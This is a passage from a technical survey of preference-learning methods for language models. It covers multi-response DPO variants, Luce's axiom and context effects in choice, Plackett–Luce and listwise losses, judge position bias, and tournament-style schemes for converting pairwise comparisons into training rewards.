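Multi-Preference Optimization (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) is a version of DPO that contrasts sets of responses. It uses DPO's implicit reward in the probability formula for Y⁺ and Y⁻ and trains the policy to maximize that probability. With one response in each set, it is ordinary DPO. Gupta and colleagues proposed it because developers often have many responses per prompt, while DPO typically uses only the best and the worst. They report an improvement of up to about 17.5% in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 over the best baseline.

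The formula gives the probability that a single pick falls in the good set, which isn't quite the judgement an annotator makes when sorting every response. It also doesn't rank the responses within the good set. The gradient of the loss pushes up each good response in proportion to its current e^r, so the response the policy already favours most gets the largest push.

A reward model can create the sets instead of people. In one version of the method, a response counts as good if the model scores it above the average for its prompt. With scores of 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72, only the last response is good, so a gap of 0.01 separates good from bad. A weighted variant gives more influence to responses far from the average. Both versions still assign one value to each response, so they satisfy Luce's axiom and can go wrong on split votes in the same way.

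### When another option changes the choice

Research on human choice has found other violations of the axiom. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood, 2013) lists three effects as central to the field. In the similarity effect, a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles, as the extra informative answers did. In the attraction effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the originals makes that original more popular. In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when a new option makes it the middle of the range.

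In a classic 1992 demonstration of the attraction effect, Simonson and Tversky offered one group a choice between $6 and an elegant Cross pen, and 36% took the pen. A second group could also choose a less attractive pen. Only 2% chose it, but the share choosing the Cross pen rose to 46%. The odds of choosing the Cross pen over the cash rose from 0.56 to 0.88, although Luce's axiom requires them to stay the same. If each option has a fixed score, adding a third option can only reduce how often people choose the other two.

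A model that reads the whole set can represent this, because the score it gives the Cross pen can depend on the presence of the other pen. So can a fairly simple rule for combining criteria. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proves that combining ranks on a fixed set of criteria is enough to produce the attraction effect. Consider three more health answers:

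| Answer | Accuracy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| M | 8 | 3 |
| N | 3 | 8 |
| P | 6 | 2 |

Suppose a judge gives accuracy a weight of 0.4 and warmth 0.6, and awards an answer one point on each criterion for every rival it beats. If the set contains only M, which is more accurate, and N, which is warmer, N wins by 0.6 to 0.4. M beats a third answer, P, on both criteria, but N beats P only on warmth. Adding P therefore changes the totals to 1.4 for M and 1.2 for N, so M wins even though the judge's weights haven't changed. A weighted sum of the actual scores gives M 5 and N 6 whether or not P is in the set.

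### Preferences or biases

*Extending Compromise Models* describes a dispute over whether the compromise effect is a rational inference or a bias. On the rational account, shoppers who are unsure how much quality they need use the range on offer as a clue to what other people want, so a middle option is a sensible guess.

For training a chatbot, I think the useful distinction is between noticing and wanting. 

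Comparing responses may help a judge notice an invented fact, and that benefit is worth keeping. But a user normally sees only one response, so a preference for M that exists only because P was also in the training set doesn't help the user.

The human evidence may not carry over to chatbot answers either. Attraction effects appear most reliably when experimenters describe options by a few numbers, such as a price and a quality rating, and written answers are more like real products than like rows of numbers. Later researchers repeated five studies that had used more natural options, including two studies by Simonson and Tversky, and couldn't reproduce any of the results.

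Language models show some of these effects. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found attraction effects when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between job candidates, and strong signs of a compromise effect in GPT-4. However, GPT-4 showed no attraction effect in the initial experiment on mechanical engineers.

A newer test, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), found the similarity effect instead. A model called Jev chose labels for bank customers' messages before and after further labels were added. The top choice changed for 5% to 6% of messages with most kinds of added label, and for 15% with a near-copy of an existing one. Adding a label similar to the wrong answer moved the odds towards the right one, which is the opposite of attraction. The shift was small, equivalent to moving a probability from 50% to about 52.5%.

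Both tests used short descriptions or labels. The Oppenheimer experiment used real responses but tested split votes, and no one seems to have directly tested attraction or compromise among chatbot responses. The case for joint reading therefore depends on whether it makes judges more accurate.

### Joint reading in translation

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report the clearest accuracy figures in *GRRM*. They had models judge translations either separately or as a set, then measured the share of pairs that each judge ordered correctly, averaged over six tests. Five of the tests used human ratings. The sixth paired an expert's translation of a difficult passage, such as one with slang or idioms, with a model's translation.

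| Judge | Reading | Human ratings | Difficult passages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Separate | 57.2 | 51.3 | 56.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Joint | 66.4 | 88.9 | 70.1 |
| 7B, with written reasons | Separate | 50.6 | 38.4 | 48.6 |
| 7B, with written reasons | Joint | 62.5 | 73.9 | 64.4 |
| 7B, Bradley–Terry | Separate | 62.8 | 58.8 | 62.1 |

Both judges that wrote reasons did better when they read the translations together. Part of the gain probably comes from breaking ties. Judges that scored each translation separately often gave several the top score, and the measure counts a tie as an error unless the ratings are also tied. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model did as well as the joint 7B judge on human ratings. The joint judge's higher average comes entirely from the difficult passages, where it compared only two translations at a time.

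The difference was larger in policy training. Yang and colleagues trained their 7B reward models only on Chinese and English, then used them to train policies on many languages. For translations from English into seven other languages, an LLM judge scored the starting policy at 65.7. The score was 64.9 after training with the Bradley–Terry model, 8.2 with the separate written judge, and 83.9 with the joint judge. The policies trained on separate scores had started answering in English. Comparing an English response with a German one may make the mistake obvious, though this wouldn't help if every response in the group were in English.

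Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a relative judge may reward the best response in a group even when all the responses are poor. GRPO also has this problem when responses are scored separately, because subtracting the group's average score removes any sign that the whole group was poor.

### The Ranking Reward Model

The Ranking Reward Model, which *From Absolute to Relative* introduced in January 2026, takes four responses together as input and predicts their order. Its training data rank every correct response above every incorrect one. Within each class, the order comes mostly from a scalar reward model's scores, but a stronger language model supplies it when those scores contradict the known answers. The Ranking Reward Model therefore learns largely to reproduce a scalar model's order, and has little opportunity to learn preferences that depend on which other responses are in the set.

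For open-ended tasks, a response with rank k out of n gets a reward of

$$\frac{n-k}{n-1}$$

so four responses get 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. For maths and logic, the rank instead adds a small bonus to the reward for a correct answer. This gives GRPO something to learn from when all the responses are right or all are wrong, in which case the usual advantages are zero.

An eight-billion-parameter policy averaged 65.9% on eight maths benchmarks with this version, compared with 62.9% with GRPO. But an ablation with a smaller policy suggests that the ranker contributed only part of such gains. On four benchmarks, ordinary GRPO averaged 36.3%. Putting correct responses first and ordering the rest at random gave 37.5%, and using the Ranking Reward Model gave 38.0%. The advantage over GRPO was one point with groups of eight but disappeared with groups of 16, where both methods averaged 55.4% on the full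 set of benchmarks.

On WritingBench, policies trained with two scalar reward models scored 72.9 and 73.1. Converting the reward models' scores to ranks raised these results to 73.6 and 74.7, and the policy trained with the Ranking Reward Model scored 81.3. However, the Ranking Reward Model had learned from a new dataset of ranked responses by models of different sizes, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of reading responses together from that of the new data.

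### Ranking the correct answers

*Prioritizing the Best*, from April 2026, applies joint ranking to questions about images. A program first checks each final answer. An LLM judge then reads all the responses with correct answers and sorts them into tiers by the quality of their reasoning, with ties allowed. If K responses are correct, a response that ranks above b of them and ties with c others scores

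$$\frac{b+c/2}{K-1}$$

If the judge puts one response first, ties two for second and puts one last, their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Subtracting the average gives 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. The method adds these values to the reward of 1 for a correct answer and gives incorrect responses no reward.

The paper's main measure is the share of responses that have the right answer and reasoning that supports it.

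| Reward | Right answer | Right answer, inconsistent reasoning | Right answer, consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| With separate scores | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| With group ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

Separate scores already removed most of the inconsistent reasoning. Group ranking added another 2.4 points, mainly because more answers were correct. The comparison isn't perfectly matched because only the group judge's prompt included the reference answer.

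Group ranking also gave more stable rewards in the repeated-judging experiment described earlier, with a variance of 0.016 against 0.026 for separate scores. Some of this difference may arise because the ranking reward is always zero for an incorrect response, which lowers the average variance if the calculation includes those responses.

Rewards can be stable but inaccurate. A judge that tied every response would produce rewards with zero variance and give the policy no training signal. A judge that always ranked the first response highest would also have zero variance if the order stayed fixed, but its rewards would be wrong.

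### Long responses and their order

All the responses in a group have to fit into the judge's input. In the maths experiments with the Ranking Reward Model, each response could run to 8,192 tokens, so four could total about 33,000 tokens and eight about 66,000. The method splits a group of eight into two sets of four. The judge never compares responses across the two sets, so the best response in a weak set gets the same initial rank as the best in a strong one. Only later adjustments for correctness and length can separate them.

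Larger sets may also reduce accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained their judge on two to four translations at a time and warn that it may do worse on much larger groups. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes lists of four to eight as typical and advises against more than 16, but gives no data.

The effect of position is harder to control with groups than with pairs. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of older open models compare responses in both orders, and 55.4% of the verdicts reversed. Random choices would reverse only half the time, so position must have influenced the verdicts. Jev showed almost no preference for the first option, so the bias isn't inevitable.

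A pair has two possible orders, but four responses have 24 and eight have 40,320, so a judge can't try them all. Averaging over a few random orders helps, but each order requires rereading the whole set. With eight random orders, a joint judge makes as many calls as one that scores eight responses separately, and each call is about eight times as long.

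## List-wise learning from full rankings

Choosing the best of eight responses has eight possible outcomes, while ranking them has 40,320, so a full ranking can contain much more information. But the function developers usually fit to rankings still gives each response a single score.

### Ranking as repeated choice

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on until only one remains. At each step, a response's chance of being picked is its worth divided by the total worth of the responses still available.

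Suppose A, B and C have worths of 4, 2 and 1. The annotator picks A first with probability 4/7, then B over C with probability 2/3, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 8/21, or about 38%. The reverse ranking has a probability of 1/21, or about 5%.

In terms of scores, where worth is e^r, the probability of ranking K responses in the order y₁, y₂, …, y_K is

$$\Pr(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{r(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(y_j)}}$$

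The loss is minus the logarithm of this product, so a ranking of K responses contributes K − 1 terms, one for each choice.

Every fraction is the formula for choosing from a set, so the model satisfies Luce's choice axiom at each step. It also assumes that each pick depends only on which responses are left. If an annotator puts A first, the model's prediction about B and C stays the same.

### Splitting a ranking into pairs

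The InstructGPT paper instead splits its rankings into pairs and adds up the Bradley–Terry losses. This treats every pair as a separate judgement, even though A over B and B over C already imply A over C. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs but holds at most 18.5 bits of information, while 36 independent choices could hold 36 bits.

Because of this overlap, when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, each response could appear in up to eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They solved this by training on all the pairs for a prompt together, so the network processes each response only once. Accuracy on new data also improved. They divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs, so a ranking of nine responses counts no more than a ranking of four.

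*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two approaches mathematically. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that annotators rank according to Plackett–Luce. Under these assumptions, both methods' estimates approach the true weights as the data grow, but the full-ranking estimate has a smaller variance in large samples. In simulations with up to 500 rankings, the full-ranking method had smaller errors, and its advantage was greater with nine responses per ranking than with four.

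The result supports InstructGPT's shortcut of splitting rankings into pairs, which wastes some information but still leads to the right answer. It is weaker evidence for switching to Plackett–Luce, because the theory and the simulations both assume that annotators follow that model. When a model is true, fitting it directly is the most efficient method in large samples. If annotators don't rank by repeatedly choosing the best remaining response, either method could be better.

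(Recovering the weights well on average doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which always picking the one with the highest estimated score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons there are. A response that rarely appears in the data can get a high score by luck, so they recommend penalising uncertain estimates.)

### Giving the top of the list more weight

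Search engines face a similar problem, and their designers care more about the first few results than about the order further down. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, apply a ranking loss from that field to DPO. The method still splits a list into pairs, but it multiplies each pair's loss by the weight

$$\Delta_{ij}=\left|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\right|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

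Here ψ is a response's quality label between 0 and 1, and τ is its current rank under the policy's implicit rewards. The first factor gives more weight to pairs that differ a lot in quality, and the second to pairs that involve the top of the list.

For example, three responses might have labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, or of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Plackett–Luce and equally weighted pairs treat these lists identically because the order is the same. If the policy already ranks the responses correctly, the new loss gives the most weight in each list to the pair made up of the first and last responses, and that weight is about 50 times larger for the first list. Within the first list, the pair of top two responses gets four times as much weight as the pair of bottom two.

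Liu and colleagues had a policy write eight responses to each prompt. A separate model compared every pair, and each response's label was its average probability of winning. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which an LLM judge preferred the trained policy's response to a reference answer.

| Loss | Summaries, 770M policy | Dialogue, 770M policy | Summaries, 11B policy | Dialogue, 11B policy |
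|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with equal weight | 67.1 | 44.8 | 82.4 | 68.8 |
| Plackett–Luce | 67.1 | 43.3 | 82.0 | 68.8 |
| Weighted pairs | 68.3 | 47.9 | 83.8 | 69.8 |

Plackett–Luce did no better than equally weighted pairs, despite its theoretical advantage. The weighted loss did best in every column, usually by 1 or 2 points. Human raters also preferred it, choosing its summaries as the best of three 40% of the time, against 19% for equally weighted pairs and 16% for Plackett–Luce. In dialogue, they chose it 27% of the time, against 20% for each of the other two.

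These gains don't come from lists alone, because the weighted loss is the only one of the three that uses the sizes of the labels. The labels are averages of pairwise results, so nobody ranked these lists. Liu and colleagues ran one test on human rankings of three responses each, and the weighted loss won 27.1% of comparisons, against 25.5% for equally weighted pairs and 23.5% for Plackett–Luce. The test had only 155 prompts, so the lead over equally weighted pairs was two and a half wins, counting each tie as half a win.

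Longer lists helped most of the methods, and the weighted loss was the only one that kept improving reliably as the lists grew.

### Building a list from pairwise answers

A developer can also build a ranking from pairwise comparisons. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) does this with clips of simulated robots performing tasks such as pressing a button or closing a box. Each comparison records only which of two clips is better, or that they tie. The paper's method, LiRE, places each new clip in a ranked list by comparing it with a clip near the middle, then with one near the middle of the remaining half, and so on.

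With 500 answers, LiRE produces five lists containing about 237 clips in total, which imply roughly 5,700 pairwise comparisons. Asking about 500 unrelated pairs would cover 1,000 clips but give only 500 comparisons.

Choi and colleagues also changed the reward function so that their network outputs a clip's worth directly, instead of its logarithm as in the usual Bradley–Terry setup. This exaggerates differences among the best clips when the robot trains on the reward. The table shows their success rates with 500 answers, averaged over eight tasks.

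| Reward function | Unrelated pairs | Ranked lists |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 40.4% | 45.9% |
| Usual, with longer training | 56.7% | 74.6% |
| Worth used directly | 53.7% | 74.8% |

Lists improved results in every row, though only by about 5 points with the usual function and ordinary training. In a small human test on one task, an author answered 200 questions for each method. With the usual function, the success rate was 38.0% for unrelated pairs and 78.3% for lists.

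Choi and colleagues still trained the reward model in these experiments on pairs, which they extracted from the finished lists. A simplified list-wise loss, which used only each clip's chance of coming first, did worse on average, at 67.0%, but almost all of the difference came from one task. On the other seven tasks, the averages were 74.0% and 74.2%. With 1,000 answers, the pairwise loss had a clearer advantage, at 82.9% against 70.1%. The benefit of LiRE therefore seems to come from choosing questions that connect the clips, and it doesn't require a list-wise loss.

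LiRE also relies on transitivity to fill in comparisons that nobody made. In the main experiments, a program answered the questions using the true reward, so its preferences could hardly form cycles. Choi and colleagues found that the method still performed well when they reversed up to 30% of the answers at random, but random reversals don't test the effect of systematic cycles.

Suppose LiRE used a majority vote to decide each comparison between the three health answers. It starts with A and places B below it because A wins. If it compares C with B next, B wins, so C goes to the bottom and the ranking is A, B, C. Nobody compares C with A, although C would win by two votes to one. If it compares C with A first, C wins, so the ranking is C, A, B. Which answer ranks first therefore depends on the order of the comparisons, and the cycle never appears in the data.

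### Second choices in a divided public

Rankings can distinguish between populations whose pairwise votes are identical. Suppose half the people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would in a population where all six possible orders were equally common. Only the rankings show that B is everyone's second choice in the first population.

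This could matter a great deal to a developer whose chatbot can give only one answer. A might be a blunt answer that half the users love and half hate, C a very gentle answer with those reactions reversed, and B a compromise. B is then the only answer that nobody ranks last. In the population with all six orders, there is no reason to favour any of the three answers.

The pairs don't record which judgements came from the same person. If the developer labelled every pair with the annotator's identity, the complete set of pairs would contain the same information as the rankings. InstructGPT processes a ranking's pairs together, but its loss still doesn't use the fact that they came from the same person, because it only adds up the loss on each pair.

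Plackett–Luce takes whole rankings as input, but it loses almost all of the extra information too. A and C are in symmetrical positions, so give each a worth of 1 and let B's worth be b. Each of the two observed rankings then has the probability

$$\frac{1}{2+b}\cdot\frac{b}{1+b}$$

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives b² = 2, so B's worth is about 1.414. The table compares this fit with the two populations.

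| | B beats A | B first | B second | B last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided population | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| All six orders equally common | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Plackett–Luce fit to the divided population | 59% | 41% | 34% | 24% |

The model predicts that B comes first 41% of the time, more often than A or C, although nobody puts it first. It also gets the pairwise probabilities wrong, whereas a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the split pairs would get them exactly right. The average loss per ranking is 1.763, compared with 1.792 for guessing uniformly among the six orders and 0.693 for the true probabilities. The fit therefore achieves less than 3% of the possible improvement over guessing.

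B gets the highest worth because it always wins the second choice. If all three worths were equal, B would be expected to win 1/3 of first choices and 1/2 of second choices, or 0.83 wins per ranking. It wins once per ranking, so fitting the model raises B's worth until the expected number is 1. A model with one score per response can't represent a response that always loses the first choice and always wins the second.

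Having a judge read all three responses together doesn't solve this. If the judge outputs one score per response and Plackett–Luce converts the scores into probabilities, the best scores for this set are still the same.

### Models that can represent a second choice

A mixture of Plackett–Luce models gives each of several groups its own scores. The probability of a ranking is then

$$\Pr(\text{ranking})=\sum_g p_g\Pr_g(\text{ranking})$$

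where p_g is the share of people in group g and Pr_g is the Plackett–Luce probability under that group's scores. For the divided population, one half could have worths of 100, 10 and 1 for A, B and C, and the other half could have the reverse. The mixture then puts B second 82% of the time, and spacing the worths further apart brings this as close to 100% as you like. It also predicts an even split on every pair.

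This works because an annotator's first pick now affects the prediction of the second. Someone who puts A first almost certainly belongs to the first group, and so almost certainly prefers B to C.

Fitting a mixture to short rankings is difficult. Rankings of three responses can't determine a mixture of three groups, because the shares of the six possible orders provide only five free numbers and the mixture has eight parameters. Rankings of four responses provide 23 free numbers for a mixture with 11 parameters. Even then, a developer who has only one or two rankings per prompt must assume that the same groups appear across prompts.

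Context-dependent choice models instead let a response's score depend on which others are still available. A simple version adds up an effect u for each of the other responses in the set Y:

$$r(y\mid Y)=\sum_{z\in Y,\;z\neq y}u(y,z)$$

Suppose A and C each gain 10 points when the other is available and lose 5 when B is available, while B always scores 0. With all three available, A and C each score 5, so B almost never comes first. Once the annotator has picked A, B scores 0 and C scores −5, so B comes second 99% of the time. The model gives each of the two observed rankings, A > B > C and C > B > A, a probability of 49.5%.

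But the model reaches the right result for the wrong reason. If new annotators compare only B and C, it predicts that 99% of them will choose B, although the population splits evenly between the two. It makes this error because it can't distinguish people who have just picked A from people who never saw A. A context-dependent model makes sense when the other responses change what people think of B, but a mixture makes more sense when people have different preferences.

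### How reliably people rank long lists

Rankings are only useful if annotators can produce them reliably. Zhu and colleagues restrict their analysis to short lists because people can store and process only a limited amount of information at once. They cite Saaty and Ozdemir (2003), who recommend asking for preferences over no more than seven options, whereas InstructGPT's annotators sometimes ranked nine.

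There is much less evidence about how quickly reliability falls as lists of chatbot responses get longer. Agreement was 73% among InstructGPT's annotators and 77% among a separate group who produced no training data, but neither figure is broken down by list length, so neither shows whether people ranked nine responses less carefully than four.

Exact agreement would decline somewhat as rankings get longer, even if annotators stayed fully attentive. Suppose annotators follow Plackett–Luce and each response has a 73% chance of beating the next one down. An annotator would then reproduce the whole order 31% of the time with four responses, but only 3% of the time with nine. Responses far apart in the order would still rarely be reversed, so a long ranking can be informative even when some nearby responses are out of order.

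If the list is built from pairwise comparisons, no one has to hold nine responses in mind at once. Inserting the responses one at a time by binary search takes at most 21 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 36. However, one wrong answer early in a search can put a response in the wrong half of the list.

### List-wise judges and rephrased prompts

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested how well reward models and LLM judges do when different users want different things. Its benchmark has 1,097 sets of four responses, covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. The responses in a set answer the same request in styles that vary in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure.

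For each of the four responses in a set, a language model wrote a prompt that should make that response the best. In one set, the responses define armed robbery. A short, formal definition suits someone preparing legal documents, while a long, casual explanation suits someone running a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt has two paraphrases, which gives 12 prompts per set and 13,164 in total.

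Zhou and Li tested 24 judges. The pointwise judges rated each response from 1 to 10, and the list-wise judges ordered all four responses at once. Another method, the verifier, scores each response by the probability that the model answers "YES" when asked whether the response is good. The table shows how often a judge preferred the intended response in a pair, how often it put that response first out of four, and how often it gave exactly the same ranking for all three phrasings.

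| Judge | Method | Pairs | Best of four | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Scalar | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3, 235B | List-wise | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| Qwen3, 235B | Pointwise | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | List-wise | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Pointwise | 52.51% | 29.15% | 42.26% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Verifier | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |
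| Qwen2.5, 7B | List-wise | 58.23% | 36.84% | 1.64% |
| Random ranking | | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |

The best scalar model matched the best list-wise judge in accuracy, even though the list-wise judge was about thirty times larger. The list-wise judge did better on reasoning, by 70.6% to 65.9%, and slightly worse in the other three areas. A scalar model can do well here because the prompt includes what the user wants, so the model can give the same response different scores for the lawyer and the workshop leader. Still, every judge picked the intended response from the four less than half the time.

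Pointwise accuracy is low partly because the benchmark counts ties as errors. The 7B Qwen model got only 43.8% of pairs right when it gave whole-number ratings, which is worse than guessing. The verifier method used the same model and also judged one response at a time, but its scores almost never tie, and it reached 66.8%. The advantage of list-wise over pointwise judging is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the table.

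Zhou and Li attribute the list-wise judges' inconsistency to the difficulty of choosing among 24 possible orders at once, which makes small changes in the prompt matter more. But they also shuffled the responses before each list-wise judgement, and they don't report a test with the order held fixed. Some of the changes in ranking may therefore come from the order of the responses, which can't affect a scalar model, rather than from the wording of the prompt.

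The consistency measure is also very strict. A judge that picks the same winner every time but swaps third and fourth place counts as inconsistent, even though each prompt specifies only which response should come first and the other three have no correct order. The swap does not affect best-of-N sampling, but it would add noise to a training method that rewards every position in the ranking.

A judge can be consistent without being accurate. Two models trained with DPO kept the same ranking 56% to 59% of the time, about as often as the best scalar model, but preferred the intended response in only 54% to 55% of pairs.

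## Turning comparisons into a training signal

Algorithms such as GRPO need one number for each response that the policy writes. A joint model, a vector model or a criterion-by-criterion judge produces comparisons instead, so developers have to compress these into one number per response. The usual way is to average a response's results against a set of opponents:

$$r_i=\sum_j q_j\,\Pr(y_i\succ y_j)$$

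Here q_j is the weight on opponent j, and the weights add up to 1. Most of the methods below differ mainly in which opponents they use. When preferences form a cycle, the choice of opponents can determine which response ranks highest.

### Comparison costs

The most thorough method compares every pair in the group and uses each response's win rate. For 16 responses to one prompt, this takes 120 comparisons, and training repeats the process for every prompt. Several other methods need fewer comparisons. An anchor method compares every response with the same one. A circle compares each response with the next, and the last with the first. A knockout drops the loser of each match, while a Swiss tournament keeps every response and pairs those that have the same record so far.

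| Method | Comparisons for K responses | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One anchor from the group | K − 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Knockout | K − 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Circle | K | 8 | 16 |
| Swiss tournament | about (K/2) log₂ K | 12 | 32 |
| Anchor round, then knockout | 2K − 2 | 14 | 30 |
| All pairs | K(K − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 |

Scoring K responses one at a time takes K calls. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes showing the judge each pair in both orders, which doubles the counts in the table.

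In the health example, comparing all pairs gives a three-way tie. With A as the anchor, C beats A and B loses to it, so the order is C, A, B. With B as the anchor, the order is A, B, C. In a knockout, one of the three answers skips the first round, and that answer always wins, so the winner depends only on the draw. If A skips the first round, for instance, B beats C and then loses to A.

Choosing the anchor at random makes each of the three orders equally likely. Their effects cancel over many updates, so on average a random anchor gives the same signal as using all pairs, but with more noise.

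### Anchors from inside and outside the group

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains models for creative writing with an algorithm called BRPO. BRPO picks a random response from the group as an anchor and has an LLM judge compare the others with it. A response that beats the anchor gets an advantage of 1, and any other response gets −1.

An unusually good or bad anchor would give nearly every response the same reward. BRPO therefore skips a prompt when too many verdicts go the same way, which means 13 or more with 16 responses. This could waste a lot of data, because if the judge ranked all 16 responses with perfect consistency, seven of the 16 possible anchors would make BRPO skip the prompt.

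Starting from a base model with no instruction training, BRPO reached 3.84 on the company's own writing test, compared with 2.83 for GRPO with a scalar reward model. The scalar model was more accurate, picking the preferred response in 64.7% and 62.8% of pairs on two writing datasets, against 57.5% and 54.8% for the pairwise judge. But the policy trained on it learned to add long explanations of how well it had met the request, about seven times as long as those of the BRPO policy.

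The advantage was smaller when training started from a fine-tuned model (3.93 against 3.69). Human evaluators preferred the BRPO policy's response in 28 of 166 comparisons and the other policy's in 18, and called the rest ties. Chance could easily produce that difference. The experiment also changed the judge and the algorithm together, so it can't show how much the anchor contributed.

An anchor can also come from another model. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to judge whether a response beats an anchor. This works only if the anchor is about as good as the policy's own responses. *QUEST* (2026), which describes how to train agents that write research reports, tried using a stronger model's report as the anchor. The policy's reports lost nearly every comparison, so almost every reward was zero. Scoring reports individually had failed in the opposite way,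 because about half the scores were close to the maximum.

A fixed anchor turns the comparisons back into a scalar reward, because each response's chance of beating that anchor never changes. In the health example, a policy trained long enough against B would always give A, while one trained against A would always give C.

### Tournaments and circles

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, tried five formats for training an agent to plan trips. They settled on a seeded knockout, which works as follows:

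1. The policy writes one response by always choosing the most probable next token, and writes the others by random sampling.
2. The judge compares each of the others with the first response, which gives a preliminary ranking.
3. A knockout pairs the strongest response with the weakest, the second strongest with the second weakest, and so on, so that good responses don't eliminate each other early.
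4. The final ranking depends on how far each response got, with average scores separating those that went out in the same round.

The ranks then become rewards, equally spaced from 1 down to 0. The table shows, for groups of eight responses, how often the trained agents beat reference answers from strong proprietary models.

| Format | Comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | | 16.4% |
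| One anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss tournament | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination (out after two losses) | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout did almost as well as all pairs with half the comparisons. However, its lead over the single anchor comes entirely from one of the five kinds of task, finding nearby places, where it won 69.9% of the time and the anchor 41.3%. On the other four, the seeded knockout averaged 23.2%, the anchor 24.4% and all pairs 24.5%. Each kind of task had only 50 test questions, so the extra matches may help less than the table suggests.

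In the main experiment, the seeded knockout reached 41.8%, while GRPO with single scores stayed at 16.4%. The comparison favours the tournament because its judge also received the agent's reasoning and tool use, while GRPO's judge received only the final answer. The gap was narrower on writing tasks, where the tournament averaged 80.3 and GRPO 73.6.

*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) has the judge pick winners from small groups instead of pairs. It used 21 calls per prompt, compared with 28 for comparing every pair, and the resulting policy scored 6.03 points higher. Estimating the same win rates from fewer calls shouldn't beat calculating them in full, so the gain probably comes from something else, such as the judge seeing several responses together.

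*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA compares responses in a circle. The policy writes 16 responses, and the judge compares each with the next and the last with the first, which takes 16 calls instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. For each pair, the judge gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and also gives a preference score from 1 to 6 that is used only to break ties. A response's basic reward is the average of its helpfulness scores from its two comparisons.

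Counting wins instead of averaging scores would work badly when responses are arranged in a circle and each is compared only with its two neighbours. Even with a perfect judge, the eighth-best of 16 responses would beat both neighbours about 27% of the time, which would tie it with the best response. Averaging the helpfulness scores reduces this problem, though each score may still depend on which neighbour the judge saw alongside the response.

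Each response in the circle appears once in first position and once in second. Otherwise, a judge's position bias can favour the same responses in every match. In the image experiment described earlier, *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* found that judging each pair in only one order gave the first image in a group an average reward of 0.625 and the last 0.376, although the order was unrelated to quality. Judging in one order picked the same best image as judging in both orders in only 56% of groups.

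### Playing against the current policy

Comparing a policy's responses with one another makes the policy its own opponent. This is how a cycle can still affect training after the comparisons become single numbers. Suppose the policy currently gives health answer A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. Counting a comparison between identical answers as half a win, the win rates are:

| Answer | Current share | Win rate against the policy |
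|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.500 |
| B | 20% | 0.433 |
| C | 20% | 0.567 |

C has the highest win rate because it beats A, the most common opponent, so training makes C more probable. Once C is common, B has the highest win rate, and once B is common, A does. All three have a win rate of 0.5 only when the policy produces each a third of the time.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose making this balance the goal of training. They first fit a model of pairwise preferences, then look for the policy that does best against its strongest rival:

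$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\Pr(\pi\succ\pi')$$

The probability measures how often people prefer a response from π to one from π′. The policy π* is again the von Neumann winner, and the name Nash comes from game theory. If two players each choose a policy to try to win the comparison, and both choose π*, neither can gain by switching.

Munos and colleagues point out that maximising a win rate can conflict with maximising an average score, even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. For example, suppose one policy always gives a response that scores 1, while another gives a response that scores 20 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The second policy has the higher average score, 2 against 1, but people prefer the first policy's response about 66% of the time.

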